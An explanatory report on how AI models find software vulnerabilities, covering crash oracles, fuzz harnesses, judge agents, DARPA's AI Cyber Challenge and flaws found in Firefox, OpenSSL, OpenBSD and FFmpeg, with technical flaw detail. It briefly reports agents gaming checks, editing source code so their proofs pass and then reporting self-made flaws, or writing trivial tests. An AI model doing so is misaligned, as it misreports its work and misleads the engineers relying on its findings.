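If a model has only imagined that a check is missing, it can't make AddressSanitizer record an illegal memory access, however convincing its explanation is. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 suspected flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser, and all of them proved real.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments without such a check, in which GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 only read high-risk code and produced too many false alarms to be practical. The later system runs one job per target file, each on a temporary virtual machine. Its essential instruction is that this part of the code has a bug and that the agent should find it and build a test case. Telling a model that a bug exists can encourage it to invent one, but an invented bug won't produce a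 working test case.

An oracle of this kind shows only that an illegal access happened in one run of the program on one machine. It does not show that the program was at fault. This distinction is especially important for a software library, which does nothing until another program calls it. To test a library, someone has to write a fuzz harness, a small program that turns test data into calls. Suppose the chat server did reject long messages before they reached its copying code. A harness that called the copying code directly with a long message would still crash it, and AddressSanitizer would correctly report an illegal write that no real user could cause.

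Language models now write many such harnesses, often badly. *HarnessAgent*, the system in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), produced 15 real findings and 43 false crashes. Many of the false crashes came from harnesses that called a library's internal functions in the wrong state or with senseless values. *FuzzAgent* (2026) reports that 94% to almost 100% of the crashes from three other harness generators were false alarms, compared with 20% after its own agents had investigated the causes.

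Checking the harness before trusting its crashes can prevent many false alarms. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework*, had an agent try to break its own harness with awkward inputs and check that the harness called the library correctly. These checks, applied to new and existing harnesses, stopped 58 false crashes. Of the 42 reports the system then sent to software projects, developers rejected two as false alarms.

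Agents can also defeat the oracle by changing what it measures. Cloudflare found that an agent would edit the source code so that its own proof worked, then report the flaw it had created. Other agents wrote tests that proved something trivial, for example that a function meant to run commands can run them. Cloudflare now requires every proof to work on an unmodified copy of the code. Before reporting a flaw, an agent must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses.

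Mozilla allows the agent to make some changes to Firefox's source code. Firefox runs web content in a sandbox, a compartment with few privileges, and Mozilla wants to know what an attacker who already controls the sandbox could do next. The agent may therefore change code that runs inside the sandbox, as such an attacker could, but not code that runs outside it.

If the harness and the source are controlled, a memory error is about as certain as a software finding gets, though it may still matter little in practice. Mozilla rates most flaws by the kind of illegal memory access AddressSanitizer records. It assumes that any serious flaw could be exploited with enough effort, and generally doesn't build exploits to check.

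### When nothing crashes

AddressSanitizer does not detect logic flaws such as the renaming one. Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is meant to do from what it does, and recognizes, for instance, that a login function should admit only authorized users. This ability lets the model suspect a logic flaw but does not independently confirm it, because the same model inferred the rule and judged that the code breaks it.

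One remedy is to build an oracle for the particular rule, as the organizers of the Cyber Grand Challenge did with their pages of secret data. *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) recommends planting secrets in a similar way, since an agent can hardly guess a long random value. On the chat server, a tester could create a second account with a random nickname and accept the renaming flaw as real only if an agent logged in to the first account changed that nickname.

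Somebody still has to decide what to plant and what counts as success, which involves a trade-off. Suppose an agent reports that it can read files on a web server. A test that accepts any web request returning the contents of one standard file will let through some false alarms. Requiring a script that can fetch any file by name is stricter, but misses real flaws that expose only some files. Dolan-Gavitt also warns that models try to pass the test without finding a flaw, because cheating is easier.

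XBOW, whose agents test web applications, checks their findings with "validators", which are either programmed tests or language models. Dolan-Gavitt, who leads the company's AI work, prefers programmed tests, and NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* quotes the advice "not to trust language models when they tell you there's a vulnerability". But nobody has written programmed tests for many logic flaws, so another model or a person has to check those.

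### A second agent as judge

A second agent can catch mistakes that the finder overlooks in its own work. Cloudflare gives its judge a different prompt and asks it to disprove the finding. The judge cannot file findings of its own, so it has no incentive to be lenient. Ordinary code first confirms that the files named in the report exist and that the proposed test and patch are readable. A second system later judges the surviving findings again. Cloudflare runs it on a different model to check one model's work against the other's.

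By June 2026, Cloudflare's agents had produced 20,799 candidate findings, and about 12,057 passed the first round of checks. Some of the others were duplicates or needed a person to reproduce them, so not all of them were false. The findings that passed went into a pool of 13,841 with findings from another source. The second system set aside 5,442 as duplicates and 1,154 as misfiled or low-risk, leaving 7,245 for the company's engineers.

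Two agents can reach the same mistake through different files and describe it in different words, so a simple text comparison won't identify the duplicate. Comparing every pair of findings in a pool this size would take about 96 million comparisons, so Cloudflare uses ordinary code to shortlist likely matches, and an agent examines only those.

Some evidence suggests that a different model makes a better judge. *FuzzAgent* reports a test in which another model, GLM-5.2, reviewed 20 false alarms that the system had accepted, and correctly attributed 14 of them to the harness. The test included only cases that the first model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many real flaws GLM-5.2 would have rejected. *Sifting the Noise* suggests giving the judge tools as well, because a model that classifies a fixed snippet in one pass can't search other files for a check that would show whether the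 flaw is real.

Anthropic's final agent also filtered out real but trivial flaws, which a crash detector cannot distinguish from serious ones. A trivial flaw might, for example, affect one user in a million under obscure conditions.

### What repeated runs buy

Agents give different answers on different runs, so developers run them many times. Suppose that each run has a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw, and that the runs are independent. One run misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one run finds it is therefore

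1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

In Heelan's first experiment, o3 succeeded in 8 of 100 runs, so *p* was about 0.08. At that rate, the chance that at least one of thirty runs finds the flaw is 1 − 0.92^30, or about 92%. With the larger amount of code, *p* fell to about 0.01, which lowers the chance for thirty runs to 26%. Reaching 92% would then take about 250 runs.

The formula applies to one flaw with a fixed *p*, but *p* varies a lot between flaws. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from CyberSecEval 2's advanced memory tasks, GPT-4 Turbo with Naptime scored 0.32 with one attempt per task. If its chance of success had been 32% on every attempt at every task, it would have solved about 98% of the tasks within ten attempts. It scored 0.51 with ten attempts and 0.55 with twenty. It could solve some tasks easily, but on others *p* must have been so close to zero that repeated attempts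 achieved almost nothing. Similarly, one run of Cloudflare's first, simpler system found about half the flaws that several runs found together, and the flaws it found tended to be the easier ones.

Repetition also multiplies false reports, so a low *p* is useful only with a reliable oracle that can filter them out with little effort. Besides its 8 successes, o3 found no flaw in 66 runs and made 28 false reports. (These add up to 102 rather than 100, perhaps because some runs made more than one report.) At those rates, thirty runs would produce an average of 2.4 correct reports and 8.4 false ones, and someone without an oracle would have to read them all. With the larger amount of code, Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. When a reader objected that language models do not really reason, Heelan compared them to fuzzers and argued that 99% nonsense is acceptable if something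 can filter it out.

Repeated runs also make it easy to misstate the cost of a discovery. Anthropic ran its scaffold about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, which would let an outsider crash a machine over the network, cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. At an average of $20 a run, $50 would buy two runs, which would have a 0.2% chance of finding the flaw if one run in 1,000 finds it.

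The $20,000 search also produced several dozen other findings, so the full amount overstates the cost of finding this one flaw. If there were 40 findings in total, each cost about $500, before anyone was paid to check them. Anthropic also spread the 1,000 runs across different files, so they were not all attempts at the same flaw. An agent that started in the right file may have had a much better chance than one in 1,000 of finding it, so anything that points agents to the right file, such as a ranking or a recent commit, can lower the cost of a search considerably.

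## What did the AI Cyber Challenge systems find, and what did their language models add?

The AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, tested language models together with the older search methods on real software. Seven teams reached the final, each with a cyber reasoning system that had to work without human help. The organizers planted flaws in open-source projects and gave points for proving and patching them. Because the organizers knew where the planted flaws were, the results also show which ones the systems missed, which can't be measured in a search of ordinary software. The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted.

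### Planted flaws in real projects

*SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on the finalists' code and the organizers' database. Several of the researchers built the winning system and others helped organize the contest, so they know the material well but have a stake in the findings.

The scored final had 48 challenges based on 24 projects in C and Java. The projects ranged from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million for the network analyser Wireshark. In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project. In the other 32, it received a code change and looked for flaws the change introduced. The projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's public fuzzing service, and the scored ones all had fuzz harnesses, so no system had to write its own.

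The organizers counted 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. They wrote most of them by hand so that no model could have read about them, but took their inspiration from historical flaws. (A few of the 63 were real unknown flaws that turned up while the organizers were preparing the challenges.)

A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a working patch up to 6. A system could also earn a point for judging whether a warning from another tool was valid, and up to 7 for correctly linking its findings about one flaw. Wrong links lost points. Most submissions lost value with time, falling to half by the deadline. The organizers then multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

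1 − (1 − *r*)^4,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were correct. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right half the time lost only about 6%.

In the AI Cyber Challenge, proving a vulnerability only required making the program crash or misbehave in some other detectable way. Finalists in DARPA's 2016 contest had to show that they could control a program or read secret data from it. The newer contest therefore demanded less exploitation, though it tested discovery more realistically.

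### What the systems found

The final took place in August 2025 and ran for about 143 hours. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking 45 minutes per patch on average. DARPA first announced 77% and 61% because it thought there were 70 planted flaws. CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gives those older percentages.

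Both totals combine the results of all seven systems, counting a flaw if any one of them found it. No single system came close to either total. The second-place system found 28 flaws and patched 19, according to its maker, Trail of Bits (2025).

In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), at an average of two hours per patch. DARPA (2024) lists five projects for that round, including the Linux kernel, the web server nginx and SQLite. The targets and budgets changed between the two rounds, so the rise from 37% to 86% can't be attributed to progress in AI alone. The semifinal also credited a patch only if the same system had proved the flaw, which held down the number of patches.

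DARPA counted 18 real flaws in the final, six in C and 12 in Java. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. The maintainers of systemd, a Linux component, found and fixed one of the C flaws in parallel, so it was not strictly a new discovery. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, with patches for 12, and every team had found at least one. The semifinal had produced a single real flaw, in SQLite. Nobody knows how many real flaws the projects contained, so there is no success rate to compare with the 86%.

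DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. In the slides for *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the program's manager, Carney, defines this as the cost of each successful proof, patch, verdict or link, and puts total spending at $359,000. The $152 figure is hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues list 590 submissions, right and wrong, after removing duplicates, which works out to about $600 each. DARPA's count may include duplicates. Total spending comes to roughly $4,500 per distinct flaw, counting both planted and real ones, partly because seven systems kept finding the same flaws.

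### Where each team put its models

Each team could spend up to $50,000 on language models and $85,000 on computing. None spent it all.

| Team | Total points | Points for proofs | Spent on models | Spent on computing | Three most-used models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 79.6 | $29,400 | $73,900 | o4-mini, GPT-4o, o3 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 52.4 | $21,100 | $18,500 | Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 |
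| Theori | 210.7 | 54.3 | $11,500 | $20,300 | o3, Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 52.3 | $12,200 | $63,200 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 47.8 | $2,900 | $54,900 | Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 70.1 | $1,100 | $38,700 | GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1.5 | $600 | $7,100 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o mini |

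**Team Atlanta**, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, ran three separate flaw finders, one for C, one for Java and one for any language. The three shared as little as possible so that a fault in one would not stop the others. The team describes three degrees of trust in its models. Models at the lowest degree helped a fuzzer, for example by writing starting inputs. Models at the middle degree guessed details such as the format of a program's input, and a wrong guess wasted time but could not produce a false finding. Agents at the highest degree explored the code on their own and wrote inputs meant to trigger a suspected flaw. Eight more agents wrote patches.

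**Trail of Bits** divided the job into small fixed tasks and used a model only where ordinary tools fell short. The team avoided expensive reasoning models because it believed a mid-range model could handle a well-defined task. Its models wrote short Python programs to generate test inputs, which the fuzzer added to its collection and changed further. This helps with strictly formatted inputs such as database queries. Other agents found the cause of each crash, planned a fix and wrote it.

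**Theori** started from the models and kept the older tools in reserve. Theori (2025) describe the stages:

1. Language models read the code and list suspected flaws. So does Infer, a static analyser, which looks for mistakes in code without running it. About 99.9% of Infer's warnings were false alarms.
2. A model labels each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. The system ranks the reports by how much probability the model gives each label.
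3. An agent that can browse the source examines the top 20%.
4. Another agent writes an input to trigger the flaw. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all try at once, and the first to crash the program stops the other two.
5. Meanwhile a further agent writes a patch, and the system tests it against any proof that arrives.

The cheap ranking in the second stage makes the rest affordable. Ranking costs about $0.001 per report, compared with $0.50 for the agent's examination. For 10,000 reports, ranking them all and having the agent examine the top fifth costs about $1,010. Having the agent examine every report would cost $5,000.

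Theori's *Building Effective LLM Agents* (2025) reports that an agent found all three flaws in a change to nginx and raised no false alarms. Two were unchecked copies into a 16-byte buffer, like the nickname flaw. In the third, the program kept using memory after releasing it.

The code that Zhang and colleagues examined shows that five teams had agents that used models to write proofs directly, although Theori believed it was the only team to do so. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which draws on interviews from before the results, estimates that the Fuzzing Brain team produced about 90% of its proofs this way. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's system found 28 flaws, six of them real and previously unknown, and patched 14. Theori's system also used fuzzing in practice. It passed the agents' attempts to fuzzers, which sometimes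 crashed the target before the agent did.

The remaining teams relied more on fuzzing. Shellphish's models wrote grammars (rules for valid inputs) and revised them based on which code the fuzzer had not reached. 42-b3yond-6ug used fuzzing to prove flaws and models to produce starting inputs and patches. Lacrosse also used fuzzers for proofs, but had several models vote on which suspected flaws to patch.

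### Reliability decided the ranking

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to whether the systems kept running. Team Atlanta's system scored in all seven phases of the final, while Trail of Bits' stopped gaining points after the third phase and Theori's after the fourth. The most likely cause is a Wireshark challenge whose 47 harnesses took up about 21 gigabytes each, or about a terabyte in total. Lacrosse's central machine ran out of memory and never recovered, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its points for patches because of a submission bug.

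Even the winner had a narrow escape. Team Atlanta's system would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path, on the assumption that such a file was a harness. Hours before the deadline the team noticed that the organizers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the test projects, which would have switched off patching altogether. (The final's projects turned out not to have the prefix.)

Inaccurate submissions also lowered a team's score. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, mostly because of bursts of bad submissions on a few challenges. The team lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and would otherwise have finished second.

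The final ranking is therefore a poor way to compare designs. Teams that spent more on models tended to score higher, but a crashed system stops spending, so higher spending may partly reflect stability. 42-b3yond-6ug came second in points for proofs after spending $1,100 on models, about a tenth of what Theori spent. It did best in C, where it earned 49.1 points for proofs to Theori's 22.7. Theori came first in Java with 31.6, although its system's performance had declined by the fifth phase.

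### What plain fuzzing could find

Zhang and colleagues then measured how far ordinary fuzzing would have got alone. They ran standard fuzzers, with no language model, on the harnesses that could reach the planted flaws. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they repeated the experiment three times. Their counts show how differently the two languages behaved:

| | C | Java | Total |
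|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Within reach of plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by contest systems but not by plain fuzzing | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Fuzzing did badly in Java partly because the programs expect structured inputs such as XML, and partly because many of the planted flaws made a program hang or exhaust its memory. In three C projects, the organizers had deliberately made most of the flaws easy to find, to test patching and the handling of duplicates, which makes the 86% somewhat less impressive. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably ran plain fuzzing and a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

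The 22 flaws in the third row are the best evidence for what the models added. Six systems each found between 7 and 16 of them. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges that supplied a code change, so the system knew roughly where to look. Triggering some of the flaws required input in a complicated format, such as a PDF with an embedded form, while triggering others required accounting for a transformation of the input, such as compression or URL encoding.

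A transformation such as compression can stop a fuzzer. Suppose the chat server accepts only compressed messages. A random change to a compressed message usually corrupts it, so the server rejects it before reaching the code that copies the nickname. A model that has read the code can write a program that builds a message with the overlong nickname and then compresses it. Symbolic execution could in principle find such an input too, but compression produces equations that solvers handle badly.

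Zhang and colleagues credit the models with most of these 22 finds. They point out that Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had little besides basic fuzzing and language models, yet each found several. Two teams had also built directed fuzzers, which steer towards a chosen part of the code. In the code-change challenges, these fuzzers found nothing that teams without them had missed.

This is a reasonable inference rather than a measurement. Some teams brought inputs they had collected before the contest, or had improved their fuzzers and sanitizers. Longer plain fuzzing might also have found some of the 22. On the other hand, models may have sped up the discovery of flaws that fuzzing would eventually have found.

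An ablation, which reruns a system with one component removed, would show what the language models added. Zhang and colleagues ran none and list this as a limitation, explaining that moving seven large and very different systems onto one platform would have taken too many resources. Their fuzzing experiment compares whole systems with a fuzzer, not one system with and without its model.

### The flaws that escaped

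Neither the systems nor plain fuzzing found seven of the planted flaws. Two of the seven were in C, both in curl, a tool for transferring data. To reach them, an input had to pass through a chain of cryptographic steps, which in one case combined AES encryption with Base64, a text encoding. Models made small errors at each step, and one wrong byte ruins the result. This problem seems fixable, and Zhang and colleagues suggest having tools check the intermediate results.

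The Java failures centred on a single harness for PDFBox, a library that reads PDF files. Six flaws were hidden there that made the program hang or run out of memory. Hangs look much alike, so the systems mistook different flaws for duplicates and discarded them. An easily triggered hang also kept recurring and stopped the fuzzer from reaching deeper code. A person would patch the first hang and continue fuzzing, but no system tried this.

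Comparing DARPA's total of 54 with the table suggests that all seven systems missed two more planted flaws that plain fuzzing could have found. Individual systems missed many others for mundane reasons. One flaw was an integer overflow that AddressSanitizer does not detect. Several teams had included the right sanitizer, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Another flaw crashed the program only on the second run, so systems that tested each input once discarded valid proofs.

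Later systems have done better on the same material. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) found 36 of 40 flaws in a benchmark drawn from the final, including 9 of 12 hard ones. However, DARPA had planned to publish the challenges in October 2025, so a newer model might have been trained on material about them. The system also found 41 previously unknown flaws in real projects, which is better evidence, and developers have confirmed 26 of them. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, credits Team Atlanta with finding 25 more across 16 projects since the contest.

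### What the models already knew

The contest is good evidence that a general-purpose model adds something to search. The model can read a program's input requirements and write an input that meets them, whereas a fuzzer has to find one by chance. The contest wasn't designed to test whether the model needs exploit text to do this.

Nearly all the models were commercial products, and about 94% of the money spent on them went to Anthropic and OpenAI. The one exception among the finalists was a version of Meta's Llama that Team Atlanta had trained further and used only to help gather code for the patching agents. No team ran the same system on a second model trained without exploit text.

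No advisory described the hand-written flaws, but they were modelled on historical ones, so a model could have recognized the pattern from old write-ups. It might also have memorized the original project. Curl's source code, for example, has been public for decades, and a model trained on it could detect a planted function just because the function isn't in the original. Removing exploit text from the training data wouldn't prevent this, because the memorized text is ordinary code. The real flaws weren't inserted, so they couldn't be detected this way, though old write-ups could still have helped a model find them.

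The teams also supplied some of the knowledge in their prompts. Four gave their proof-writing agents guidance on particular types of flaw, and two gave their patching agents advice covering more than 40 types. A model trained without exploit text would have received the same guidance, and the biology experiments of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could have used it. A fair test of what the models knew would therefore have to remove this guidance from the prompts as well as exploit text from the training data.

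## What have agents found in real software since 2024?

In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organizers supplied the harnesses and planted most of the flaws. Outside the contest, researchers used models to search ordinary software without knowing how many flaws remained or which files contained them. In October 2024, Big Sleep found one flaw in SQLite, starting from a commit that people had picked. By May 2026, Anthropic and about 50 partner organizations had counted more than ten thousand serious flaws after a few weeks of searching. Better models, better scaffolds and bigger searches each explain part of this increase.

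### A flaw Heelan was not looking for

In May 2025, while Heelan was measuring how often OpenAI's o3 model could find a particular flaw in Linux, o3 reported a different one. Both flaws were in the kernel code that shares files over a network.

When somebody logs in, this code starts a session and stores a record of the user. The protocol lets a second connection join the same session. If the first connection then logs off, the server releases the memory that holds the user record. It waits for the first connection's requests to finish but not for the second's, so a request on the second connection can keep using that memory after its release, an error called a use-after-free. By then the memory may hold other data, possibly chosen by an attacker. The developers' description of their fix, reproduced by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the same cause.

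The logoff code looks correct when only one connection is considered, so to see the flaw, a reader has to consider two connections running at once and work out which objects they share. Heelan knew of no earlier public case of a language model finding this kind of flaw.

Heelan gave o3 a good deal of help. He selected the code, explained how the file server works and who might attack it, and told the model to look for use-after-frees. He also urged it to report nothing rather than raise a false alarm. Even so, o3 found the benchmark flaw in only 8 of its first 100 runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs, and the older Sonnet 3.5 in none. o3 found the new flaw in a second set of 100 runs, in which it was given more code.

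The report also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the benchmark flaw, clearing the pointer to the user record after releasing the record, was inadequate. The logoff code already did that and was still vulnerable, because a second connection could use the record in the short time before the pointer was cleared. Heelan checked o3's earlier reports and found that it had made the same mistake in some but not in others.

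Because o3 could not test its own reports, Heelan had to find the one good report among many bad ones. He concluded that models could now make expert researchers much more efficient but were not about to replace them.

### Three releases of OpenSSL

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, and researchers have examined it for decades. The security company AISLE reports that its automatic analyser found three flaws in OpenSSL between August 9 and 16, 2025, and that the company told the library's maintainers about each within hours. The flaws became public on September 30, after the maintainers had patched seven versions of the library.

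OpenSSL's next security release, on January 27, 2026, fixed twelve flaws, all found by AISLE. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company as saying it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws with 2025 identifiers, and 15 flaws across the two releases. Some dated back to 1998, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. In April 2026, AISLE said it had found five of another seven OpenSSL flaws.

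These shares compare AISLE with everyone else who was reporting flaws in OpenSSL. They don't measure how many flaws its system missed or how many of its reports were wrong, and a finder can get the largest share partly by searching more than others. Still, the maintainers accepted, patched and published the flaws, so the company isn't the only source for them.

OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits one of the twelve flaws jointly to two AISLE researchers and someone from another organization. The library failed to check certain parameters in a file that stores keys and certificates, which could overflow a buffer. The affected versions begin with 3.4, so the mistake was in fairly new code. Two finders reporting the same flaw for one release also fits the suspicion that rediscovery is becoming more common.

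### Opus 4.6 and the first Firefox search

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and said the model had already found more than 500 unknown high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. The Hacker News (2026) reports the company's statement that the model needed no special tools, scaffold or prompts. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) describes three examples: a crash in Ghostscript (which processes PDF files) and buffer overflows in OpenSC (which reads smart cards) and CGIF (which handles GIF images). Two weeks later, a contributor to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) traced the fixes. CGIF had released a corrected version, while Ghostscript had corrected its source code but not yet included the fix in a release.

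Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's coding agent to find several flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could exploit over a network, including one that was 23 years old. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes what he told a security conference about such flaws: "I have never found one of these in my life before."

The search of Firefox is better documented. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*. They first gave Opus 4.6 old versions of the browser and asked it to find flaws that were already public. It found a high percentage of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers moved to the current version.

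Twenty minutes into that search, the model reported a use-after-free bug in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs embedded in web pages. Three researchers checked the bug in turn and reported it to Mozilla with a patch the model had written. By the time they reported it, the model had produced fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla asked the researchers to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash by hand.

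The model examined nearly 6,000 files in two weeks. Its 112 reports all described real bugs and led to 22 vulnerabilities, though Ben Asher and colleagues say some of the reports were unrelated to security. Mozilla rated 14 of the vulnerabilities high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it fixed in 2025. The model was much worse at exploiting the flaws than at finding them.

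### A number in two places at once

Claude Mythos Preview followed in April 2026. The oldest flaw Anthropic announced with it had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2006 study that found fewer flaws were being discovered in OpenBSD after years of audits.

The flaw is in how OpenBSD handles TCP, the protocol that numbers the bytes two computers exchange and resends any that get lost. Suppose an OpenBSD machine has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other side has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. OpenBSD keeps a list of gaps, which now has one entry, for bytes 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, OpenBSD deletes the gaps it fills. If the acknowledgement shows a new gap further on, OpenBSD adds an entry to the end of the list.

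Carlini and colleagues explain that if one acknowledgement both deletes the only gap and creates a new one, OpenBSD tries to attach the new gap's entry to an entry that no longer exists, and the machine crashes. This should never happen, because the acknowledged range has to start at byte 11 or earlier to delete the gap and after byte 20 to create a new one.

But TCP's 32-bit numbers run in a circle, returning to 0 after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD determines which of two numbers comes first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign, which in effect takes the shorter way round the circle. In a smaller circle of 256 numbers, 145 is 134 steps forward from 11 but only 122 steps backward, so it counts as *before* 11. It is 125 steps forward from 20 and 131 steps backward, so it also counts as *after* 20. The machine crashes because both conditions hold.

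The comparison works for genuine TCP sequence numbers because they lie close together. OpenBSD checked that the *end* of an acknowledged range lay among the bytes it had recently sent, but did not check the start. This is normally harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. But an attacker could supply a start on the far side of the circle of sequence numbers, where the comparison fails.

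A fuzzer would be very unlikely to do the same. The number of starting values that satisfy both conditions equals the distance from the start of the gap to the highest acknowledged byte. If that distance is 1,000 bytes, a random 32-bit number works about once in 4.3 million tries, and each try needs a live connection with exactly one gap. A human reviewer who noticed the dangerous case would see that it required one number to meet two conditions that seemed incompatible, and would probably move on.

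### A slice that belongs to nobody

The second flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to read and write video files. People have fuzzed it so heavily that there are research papers on how to fuzz such libraries.

FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into small blocks and groups the blocks into numbered slices. To smooth the edge of a block, the decoder sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. It checks this in a table of slice numbers, where each 16-bit entry can hold a value from 0 to 65,535. The decoder first fills the table with 65,535 to mean that a position belongs to no slice.

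The 32-bit counter that numbers the slices has no upper limit. Ordinary video uses a handful of slices per frame. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535, which is also the value that marks an unowned position. A block at the edge of the frame then appears to have a neighbour in its own slice. The decoder writes to memory that belongs to no block, and the program crashes.

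The placeholder dates from 2003, and a 2010 reorganization of the code made it dangerous. Fuzzers had run this code for years, but coverage could not guide them to the flaw, because a frame with 60,000 slices runs essentially the same code as one with a few hundred. Someone reading the source needs to notice only that one number has 16 bits and the other 32.

Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg flaw critical. It lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, and they expect it would be hard to exploit. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and uncovered other flaws, three of which the project had fixed by version 8.1.

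In an internal test, Anthropic ran several models, including Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Opus 4.6, once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source projects that Google's fuzzing service covers. Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes, nearly all of the two mildest kinds. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of those kinds, a little more than double, though over 90% of its runs still found nothing. The larger difference was in the severity of the worst crashes. Ten of Mythos Preview's crashes gave it full control over what the program did next.

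### Firefox 150

Mozilla built its own system for finding vulnerabilities on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, first using Opus 4.6 and then Mythos Preview. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all, it fixed 423 security bugs that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

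| Source of the security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Mozilla's system with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other methods inside Mozilla | about 37 |
| Reports from outside | 41 |

According to Anthropic, the 271 flaws are more than ten times as many as Opus 4.6 had found for Firefox 148. Mozilla attributes the increase to more capable models and to its own better techniques for steering them and filtering their output. It says the system found an impressive number of flaws even with Opus 4.6. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes.

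Mozilla published a dozen of the reports early. In one, an HTML table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit field. Firefox limits how many rows a table cell can span, but a special value that means "to the end of the table" bypassed the limit. Fuzzers had missed this bug for years, and it closely resembles the one in FFmpeg. Another bug, which was 20 years old, arose when a table of stored values grew and moved to new memory while other code was still using the old location.

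Some of the test cases took a lot of work to build. To reach one flaw in how Firefox looks up internet addresses, the agent intercepted the system's lookup functions and acted as a malicious server. Several other flaws would let an attacker escape the browser's sandbox. Mozilla says that such flaws are notoriously difficult to find by fuzzing, and that the models cover this code much more thoroughly.

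### A thousand projects

Anthropic initially provided Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing rather than releasing it to the public. The programme let organizations that maintain important software use the model to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic says the model made nearly all of its discoveries without human steering.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that after a month most partners had each found hundreds of flaws they considered high-severity or critical. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them high-severity or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. The partners' total of more than ten thousand is hard to check, because outsiders could see few of the flaws before they were fixed.

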